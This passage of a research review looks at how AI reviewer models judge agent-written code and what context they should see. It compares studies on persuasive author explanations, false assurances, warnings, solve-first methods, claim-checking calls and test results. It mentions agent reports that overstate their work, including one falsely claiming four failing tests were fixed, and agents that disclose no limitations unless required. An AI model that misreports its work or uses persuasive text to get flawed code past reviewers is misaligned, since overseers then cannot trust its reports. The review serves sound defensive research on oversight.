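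This kind of evidence may explain the map's best result. GPT-6 Astra picked out 51 reference comments that directly explained why an implementation failed the benchmark's official tests. The map recovered 40.40% of these, compared with 30.81% for Messages and 22.90% for the diff alone. But 51 comments from three authors is a small sample. The map procedure also involved more checking of the code, so the gain can't be attributed to the tool outputs alone.

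### Finding more faults is not a verdict

The reviewers in this study wrote comments but didn't accept or reject patches. A review can match more reference comments without catching more flawed patches, for instance by finding three faults in a patch where another review found one. A reviewer can also find a minor fault, believe the author about a serious one, and pass the patch. The results are therefore compatible with JUPE's finding that explanations made judges accept more wrong answers. Recall doesn't measure whether the agent's reasons also raised false acceptance.

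The study doesn't report precision either. Luo and colleagues argue that an unmatched comment may still be right, so counting it as a false alarm would be misleading. Their published counts do rule out the explanation that reviewers found more faults simply by making more comments.

| Condition | Comments written | Reference comments matched (of 1,764) |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 1,945 | 428 |
| Messages | 1,890 | 545 |
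| Evidence-linked map | 1,994 | 574 |
| Code-first scrutiny | 2,145 | 505 |

These are totals over the six configurations, and each reference comment counts twice because two tools reviewed the same code. The messages condition matched 27% more reference comments than the diff alone while producing slightly fewer comments. Code-first scrutiny produced the most comments and gained the least of these three. That is disappointing for advocates of showing the reasons last, but they could reply that their procedure is meant to protect the verdict, which the study didn't measure.

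If the median costs are close to the averages, each additional matched fault cost about 40 cents with Messages and about $5 with the map.

Map reviews, in which the model read the record, also missed 140 of the 428 reference comments that diff-only reviews matched. Losses like these would occur if the author's account directed the reviewer's attention, but they would also occur by chance, because Song's experiment showed that two runs of the same review seldom find the same faults. Together, the diff-only and map reviews matched 714 reference comments, or 40%, compared with 33% for the map reviews alone. Running both might be worthwhile, though a second run of the map review would probably also have matched more comments.

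### A study with verdicts, and with the request always present

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. Its reviewers had to accept a patch, reject it or say they were uncertain, and they saw the original issue even when they were otherwise given only the diff. The main set contains 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to solve GitHub issues. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of the failed attempts were missing something.

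The patch alone was a poor basis for a verdict. In the small set used to design the study, Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of defects. Almost no sound patch got rejected. In one of the flawed patches, the issue asked Django to refuse any value that wasn't true or false. The agent's check looked like this:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
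    # refuse the value
```

Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through. The patch edits the right place, includes a test, and looks complete.

Even with the agent's full record added, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17% of omissions. The record wasn't the best input tested for any of the six reviewers, but those inputs included official test results, so this ranking doesn't show that the record was worse than the patch alone.

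Guo and colleagues also had a program organise the material into notes containing the changed code, the requirements, automatic warnings and extracts from the agent's summary. Nobody checked whether the notes were right. On 122 attempts outside the design set, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the flawed patches and 62% of the sound ones, while Llama rejected 70% of the flawed patches and 75% of the sound ones. The notes made both models reject more patches, but the models were not very good at telling flawed patches from sound ones.

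Notes that identified missing logic did help. The researchers removed a branch of the logic from each of 15 correct patches and told the reviewer what was missing. Llama's catch rate rose from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. An honest author could supply the same information by admitting what it had left out. In a related test, agents reporting on their own work disclosed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had introduced. But all 15 patches were flawed and every note was true, so the experiment doesn't show how often a mistaken admission would make a reviewer reject a sound patch.

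These reviewers were weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, and they read a fixed text instead of exploring a repository. A stronger reviewer that can run code might benefit more from the agent's record.

### When more context lowers the score

Several studies have varied how much a reviewer model sees, and people sometimes cite them as evidence about the author's description. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 pull requests with comments by human reviewers and tested eight models on 100 of them at three levels of context. Every model scored lower with the most context than with the least.

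| Level | What it contains | Mean score of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| A, "diff only" | Title, shortened description, a model's summary of the changes, diff | 0.147 |
| B | Level A plus code from the changed files and related code | 0.110 |
| C | Level B plus outlines of the tests | 0.105 |

The score rewards comments that match those of human reviewers and penalises invented ones. At level A, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues those reviewers had raised.

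The benchmark varied only the surrounding code. The title and description were present at every level, so the label "diff only" is misleading, and the benchmark can't show whether the author's description helps or harms.

Kumar attributes the fall in scores to diluted attention. A language model weighs the parts of its input against one another as it writes, so it may give changed lines too little weight when they arrive in one flat text with unchanged code. The main evidence is that scores fell most on issues that can only be understood from unchanged code in the same file. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on these issues dropped from 0.22 to 0.10 at level B, even though level B supplied that code.

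Dilution is only one possible cause of this strange result. Kumar measured scores, not attention, and the prompts were short, at about 2,000 tokens for level A and 2,500 for level C. Level B added code from changed files with a budget of 400 to 800 tokens, yet it was only about 200 tokens longer than level A. The added code may have displaced part of the diff, in which case the models missed issues because they never saw the relevant lines. The decline was also less regular than Kumar claims, since two of the eight models scored slightly higher at C than at B.

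Better selection can reverse the effect. Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on 1,438 code changes. They counted a success when at least one of the model's comments led a second model to make exactly the edit the human developer had made.

| Context added to the change | Successes |
|---|---|
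| None | 21.83% |
| Random code from the same commit | 23.04% |
| The surrounding function and similar code from the same commit | 25.59% |
| The same, plus definitions and uses of the names involved | 24.87% |

Some of the gain may come from the model writing more comments, since it wrote 4.1 per change with the best context and 3.1 with none. In the last row, the extra context seems to have diluted the useful context. In one case, a call passed "http" instead of "tls". The model reported the error when it saw a similar call elsewhere, but not when the researchers also added definitions. The overall loss was under one point, and the fullest context did best with a simpler prompt, so dilution seems to depend on the instructions too. According to *AACR-Bench* (2026), the effect of context also varies with the model, the programming language and whether the reviewer works as an agent.

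This gives a team grounds to keep the author's reasons short, though it isn't evidence against those reasons in particular. It also fits the finding that Luo and colleagues' reviewers did better with the messages than with the full record.

### Asking the author for a better report

A team can ask an agent for what a reviewer needs, rather than choose from what the agent happens to write. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) compared ordinary requests with "contracts" that state the objective, the files the agent may change, the acceptance criteria and the evidence it must report. Two Claude models did ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines built for the study. Three other instances of Claude then reviewed each result without knowing which kind of request produced it. They saw an ordinary description of the task, the diff, the agent's report and the visible test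 result, but not the contract. The table compares 30 matched pairs, except in the last three rows, which describe the reports in general.

| | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of evidence (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.73 |
| Ambiguity (1–5, lower is better) | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Reviewers who accepted without reservation | 86% | 93% |
| Reports that list the commands run | 7% | 70% |
| Reports that state known limitations | 0% | 80% |
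| Average length of report (characters) | 769 | 1,661 |

Evidence scores rose in 22 pairs and fell in none. The rise in acceptance was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Contracts also required 13% more tokens and 38% more time.

All the work was correct, so we can't tell from the rise in acceptance whether the reports helped reviewers recognise sound work or only made them more lenient. The evidence scores are also ambiguous, because reviewers could have rewarded the contract reports for being twice as long or for following a recognisable template.

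Two of the three reviewers noticed a false claim in one report that four failing tests had been fixed, when only two had been failing. This is a small sign that reviewers read critically. But the authors and reviewers came from the same model family, and a Claude model also ran the study and drafted the paper, so an independent replication would be useful.

The most useful finding is probably that no agent stated any limitations unless the request required it. Guo and colleagues' reviewers benefited greatly from a correct statement of what was missing, and agents seem able to provide one fairly often, so requiring a limitations section is promising. Nobody has yet tested whether such a section reduces false acceptance.

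### What has helped and what people assume helps

A current reviewer model found more faults when it was given both the request and the agent's messages. Weaker reviewers were better at rejecting flawed patches when the author correctly admitted that work was missing. Test logs and failed attempts probably help too, judging by the map and the FastAPI case, but no experiment has supplied them alone.

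The strongest argument is for giving the reviewer the request, as the 300-second timeout showed. There are few direct measurements, though, and Song's reviewer, working in a new session, scored slightly lower when it also received the generation prompt.

The benefit of giving a reviewing model the pull request description is mostly assumed. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) assumes, reasonably but without measuring it, that a model can't grasp the intent behind a change without context such as the description and the linked issue, so it supplies both. *LAURA* (2025), a review system that draws on past reviews, pull request metadata and related code, wrote worse comments when its developers removed any one of these three components, though better comments don't guarantee better verdicts.

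*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 2,823 commit messages and found that higher-quality messages were not consistently associated with more acceptances or faster reviews. The agents' messages in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* also made no clear difference to model judges' verdicts.

No study has shown that an author's arguments, separated from the request, improve a reviewer's verdicts on code. The cheapest way to learn more would be to extend Luo and colleagues' experiment with a condition in which the reviewer gets the diff, the repository and the request, but none of the agent's messages. Running that condition in all six configurations would cost about $300 at their diff-only prices.

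## Whether warnings, removal or independent checking protect the reviewer

A remedy may help a reviewer tell flawed work from sound work, or it may only make the reviewer stricter. Several tests of remedies can't show which happened, because they report either how often the reviewer accepts flawed work or how often it rejects sound work, but not both.

### One more sentence in the prompt

Cai and colleagues tried five remedies on 10 of the JUPE judges, using explanations that a model had written to persuade. Each remedy was one sentence added to the judge's instructions. Two were warnings, the first that the explanation might bias the judge and the second that it might be persuasive. The other three were directions to be conservative about accepting answers, to work out an answer independently first, or to summarise the explanation first. The values of d′ and c below are calculated from the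 average rates.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, no remedy | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Warning about bias | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
| Warning about persuasion | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| Be conservative | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Solve first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
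| Summarise first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

The explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 16 points. Warning the judges recovered about one point, having them solve the problem first recovered three, and telling them to be conservative recovered six. But the last two remedies also made judges reject more right answers, and d′, which measures how well judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones, stayed near 0.5 throughout. On average, the remedies mostly shifted the criterion, or how readily judges rejected any answer.

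Nearly three-quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two small judges, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. The 12B model's rejection rate rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers and from 9.8% to 24.8% for right ones, so its d′ didn't change. The other eight judges' rejection rate for wrong answers rose by only two percentage points on average. A team that wants a stricter reviewer would have to check that the instruction works on its own model.

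Warnings also have mixed results in code review. Shahriar and colleagues simulated a review tool and gave it misleading information about a code change. They told the models to ignore such information or to treat it as possibly misleading. The instructions helped some models, left much of the effect in place in others, and made one easier to mislead. All the code was vulnerable, so the test couldn't measure how the instructions affected the rate at which models wrongly reject safe code.

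A more specific instruction improved detection much less on new functions than on those used to select it. Liu and Gao relabelled their analyser's assurances as claims "to verify". When the assurances were false, deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions rose from 64% to 82% (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). But they had picked this method as the best of four on the same 83 functions. On 66 new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant.

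Printing the cited source line next to each claim didn't help either. Even when the line contradicted the claim, such as `return -1;` beside a note that line 12 checked an index, the model didn't use the contradiction unless the researchers asked it to check.

### Solving the problem first

A judge that works out its own answer can compare it with the author's. But if the judge's answers are usually wrong, it will often reject a right answer because it disagrees with its own, and it may accept a wrong answer because it made the same mistake.

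The JUPE results fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74% of the questions correctly on its own. When it solved the questions before judging, it rejected 37.4% of wrong answers, up from 30.8%, while its rejection rate for right answers barely changed. Gemma 3 4B answered only 38% correctly, and solving first raised its rejection rate by 11 points for wrong answers but also by 10 points for right ones. Across the ten judges, the correlation between a judge's own accuracy and the change in the gap between its two rejection rates was about 0.8. The explanation remains an inference, because Cai and colleagues didn't test it directly and ten judges are few. Persuasive explanations also swayed judges on questions they could answer, so being able to solve the task doesn't fully protect a judge.

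The nearest equivalent in code is a method Liu and Gao call commit-first, which is also the closest test so far of staged disclosure. The model audits a function without notes and gives a verdict. It then receives the notes and is told to keep its verdict unless a note it has confirmed in the code gives a concrete reason to change it.

Commit-first raised detection under false assurances by only 5 points. But it was the only method that made true notes useful, raising accuracy by 5 points when the model saw all the true notes (p = 0.023). The evidence therefore supports showing reasons last more as a way to use good information than as protection against bad information. But Liu and Gao found the gain from true notes in the same data they used to develop their methods, and they didn't test it again on new functions.

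A first verdict may give only weak protection because it can't protect a reviewer from a false assurance about a flaw that the reviewer would have missed anyway. Without notes, deepseek-chat found only 45% of the vulnerable functions in the main set.

### Taking the text away

The first row of the JUPE table also shows the effect of removing the explanation. Without it, all 10 judges rejected more wrong answers, and none of the added sentences had that effect on every judge. But the rejection rate for right answers also doubled, from 11.3% to 22.5%. Removal therefore reliably made these judges stricter, but it didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

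Liu and Gao summarise a study of misleading code comments, which found that separating unverifiable comments from the code worked better than telling the model to distrust them. This is plausible because a model may fail to ignore a comment when told to, but can't be swayed by one it never receives.

Removing claims that a reviewer could check is harder to justify. When Liu and Gao deleted every assurance from the analyser's notes, deepseek-chat's detection fell by 10 points in cases where the assurances had been true. Deleting false assurances didn't help. Each false assurance had replaced a true note about a missing check, so deleting it probably left the model with no pointer to the flaw.

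### Checking the claims in a separate call

Liu and Gao's final remedy moves the checking out of the review and into a separate call to the same model. This call receives the function and the claims about it, labels each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the line that decides the label. The reviewer then sees the notes with these results, including a list of claims that the code contradicts. The detector of unfaithful work reports similarly checks completion claims, but against the record of the session.

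Liu and Gao fixed their hypotheses before running this method once on 300 new pairs. When false assurances were present, the method raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66%. The model found 23 vulnerable functions that it had missed with the plain notes and missed 6 that it had found with them (p = 0.002). The gain for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, was not significant.

With true notes, deepseek-chat's accuracy didn't change. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model got better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones. The accuracy figure combines both kinds, so more correct flags could have offset more false ones. Liu and Gao also couldn't calculate d′ under false assurances, because they gave those only to vulnerable functions.

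On the development data, showing the reviewer which of the author's claims the code contradicted produced a gain of 13 points, compared with 6 for removing those claims. This is a reason not to discard an author's explanation after finding an error in it, since the error shows the reviewer where to look.

The checker wrongly refuted only 2% of the analyser's true assurances but 45% of its true concerns. If it treated an author's statements the same way, it would rarely reject a valid reassurance but might often dismiss an honest admission such as "I haven't tested a new order after a failure". Passing such admissions straight to the reviewer would be safer. The method also doubles the number of model calls.

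### Results of running the code

Guo and colleagues gave reviewers a much stronger check, the results of the benchmark's official tests. Some of these tests should pass only once a patch has fixed the issue, and others should keep passing. The researchers compared these results with the unchecked notes that had made reviewers reject both flawed and sound patches.

They tried two formats for the test results, one with the notes' risk warnings and one without. They used 32 patches to choose a format for each of the six reviewers, then kept that format for the other 122 patches (90 flawed and 32 sound). The d′ values below use the standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%, and "uncertain" answers count as not rejecting the patch.

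| Reviewer | Flawed patches rejected: notes → test results | Sound patches rejected: notes → test results | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% | −0.1 → 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% | 0.1 → 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% | 0.0 → 1.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% | 0.3 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% | 0.3 → 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% | 0.2 → 4.7 |

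Five of the six reviewers caught more flawed patches and also rejected fewer sound ones, which they couldn't have done just by becoming stricter or more lenient. Larger models weren't consistently better reviewers. In a separate test, raising the number of votes per patch from five to eleven changed the share of correct decisions by only one to three percentage points on average.

However, the official tests also determined which patches counted as flawed, so the reviewers had in effect been given the answers. Guo and colleagues therefore present the results as an upper bound. The results show that a weak reviewer can usually follow a decisive check, but they don't show that it can judge a patch without one.

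### Misreadings that instructions didn't prevent

The prompt's instructions were to reject a patch if the relevant official tests failed, to accept it if those tests passed and no concrete problem was visible, and not to reject it merely for being large or touching many parts of the program. On a further set of 61 correct patches, Llama still rejected 10 whose tests had passed. GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 accepted all 61.

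In one of these cases, Llama wrote that the official tests had failed and cited as evidence the line reporting that they had passed. It rejected the patch in all five votes. Guo and colleagues think it confused the test results with the issue text, which described how the program behaved before the fix. If so, even a necessary statement of intent can mislead a weak reviewer, and labelling the old behaviour clearly might help.

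Llama also made the opposite mistake. One agent had changed no code, and the test for the requested behaviour had failed. Llama accepted the empty submission in three of its five votes, citing only the older tests that still passed. Such errors were rare. Llama made one in 137 empty submissions, GPT-OSS made one and GPT-4.1 made none.

Guo and colleagues conclude that when a test result is clear, a program should act on it directly instead of asking a small model to read it. A program should also handle empty diffs directly, because Llama accepted 64 of the 137 empty submissions when it saw only the issue and the patch.

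### When nobody has the official tests

In ordinary work, somebody has to write the decisive test. Guo and colleagues built a system that first rejects empty submissions and patches that introduce certain errors a program can detect without running the code. A model then writes a test from the issue and the patch. The system keeps the test only if it fails on the original code because the requested behaviour is missing. It runs each test it keeps on the patched code and accepts the patch if the test passes or rejects it if the test fails. Llama reviews the remaining patches and may answer "uncertain".

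On 121 of the held-out patches, the system rejected 76% of the flawed ones and 66% of the sound ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.3, hardly better than the unchecked notes. The automatic stages settled only 36 patches. Llama reviewed the rest, and its reviews produced 19 of the 21 false rejections.

The generated tests were also weak evidence. Of the patches that passed one, only 30% were sound, about the same share as among all the patches that changed any code. Of those that failed, 82% were flawed, compared with about 70% overall. These rates are rough because they come from only about 20 patches.

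One generated test checked only some of the issue's requirements, so a flawed patch passed it. Other tests were too strict and failed even the reference solution. Guo and colleagues had also worried that a model that saw the patch would write a test to suit it, but they found no test that passed the agent's patch and failed the reference solution. Tests did worse when the model wrote them without seeing the patch.

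Even real output from a failed run can mislead a reviewer. In the researchers' early trials, an execution error unrelated to the patches led the reviewer to reject four of five correct ones. A reviewer should therefore get a failure log only with some evidence that the patch caused the failure, such as the same command succeeding on the original code.

### What to show, when and in what form

The table applies these results to three kinds of review. "Tested" means an experiment measured the effect on a reviewer's findings or verdicts in similar work. All the patches in Guo and colleagues' study were attempts to fix issues, so the entries for refactoring and design are inferences.

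| Case | What to show | When | In what form | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix with tests | Original request | Before the diff | The requester's words, with the old behaviour labelled as old | Inferred, mainly from diffs that are right for one request and wrong for another |
| | Diff and repository | After the request | With tools to search and run the code | Tested by OpenAI on its own reviewer |
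| | Results of decisive tests | With the diff | Plain pass or fail lines | Tested by Guo and colleagues, with official tests |
| | Failure of a required test | Before the model reviews | A program rejects the patch | Inferred from the misreadings |
| | Author's assurances | After a first verdict | Each labelled as confirmed, unclear or contradicted by the code | Inferred from Liu and Gao's tests with an analyser's notes |
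| | Author's admitted gaps | With the diff | Unfiltered, as places to look | Inferred from reviewers' use of correct notes about missing logic |
| Refactoring | Behaviour that must stay the same | Before the diff | A list, with any intended exceptions | Inferred |
| | Test results for the old and new code | With the diff | The same tests, side by side | Inferred from the bug-fix results |
| | "Nothing else changes" | After a first verdict | A claim to check by giving both versions inputs that the tests don't cover | Inferred |
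| Design proposal | Requirements and constraints | Before the proposal | Without the case for the chosen design | Inferred |
| | The proposal | After the reviewer has sketched its own design | Without the rejected alternatives | Inferred from solve-first results, and only for a reviewer capable of the task |
| | Reasons and rejected alternatives | After a first verdict | Facts to check, kept apart from the author's conclusions | Inferred |
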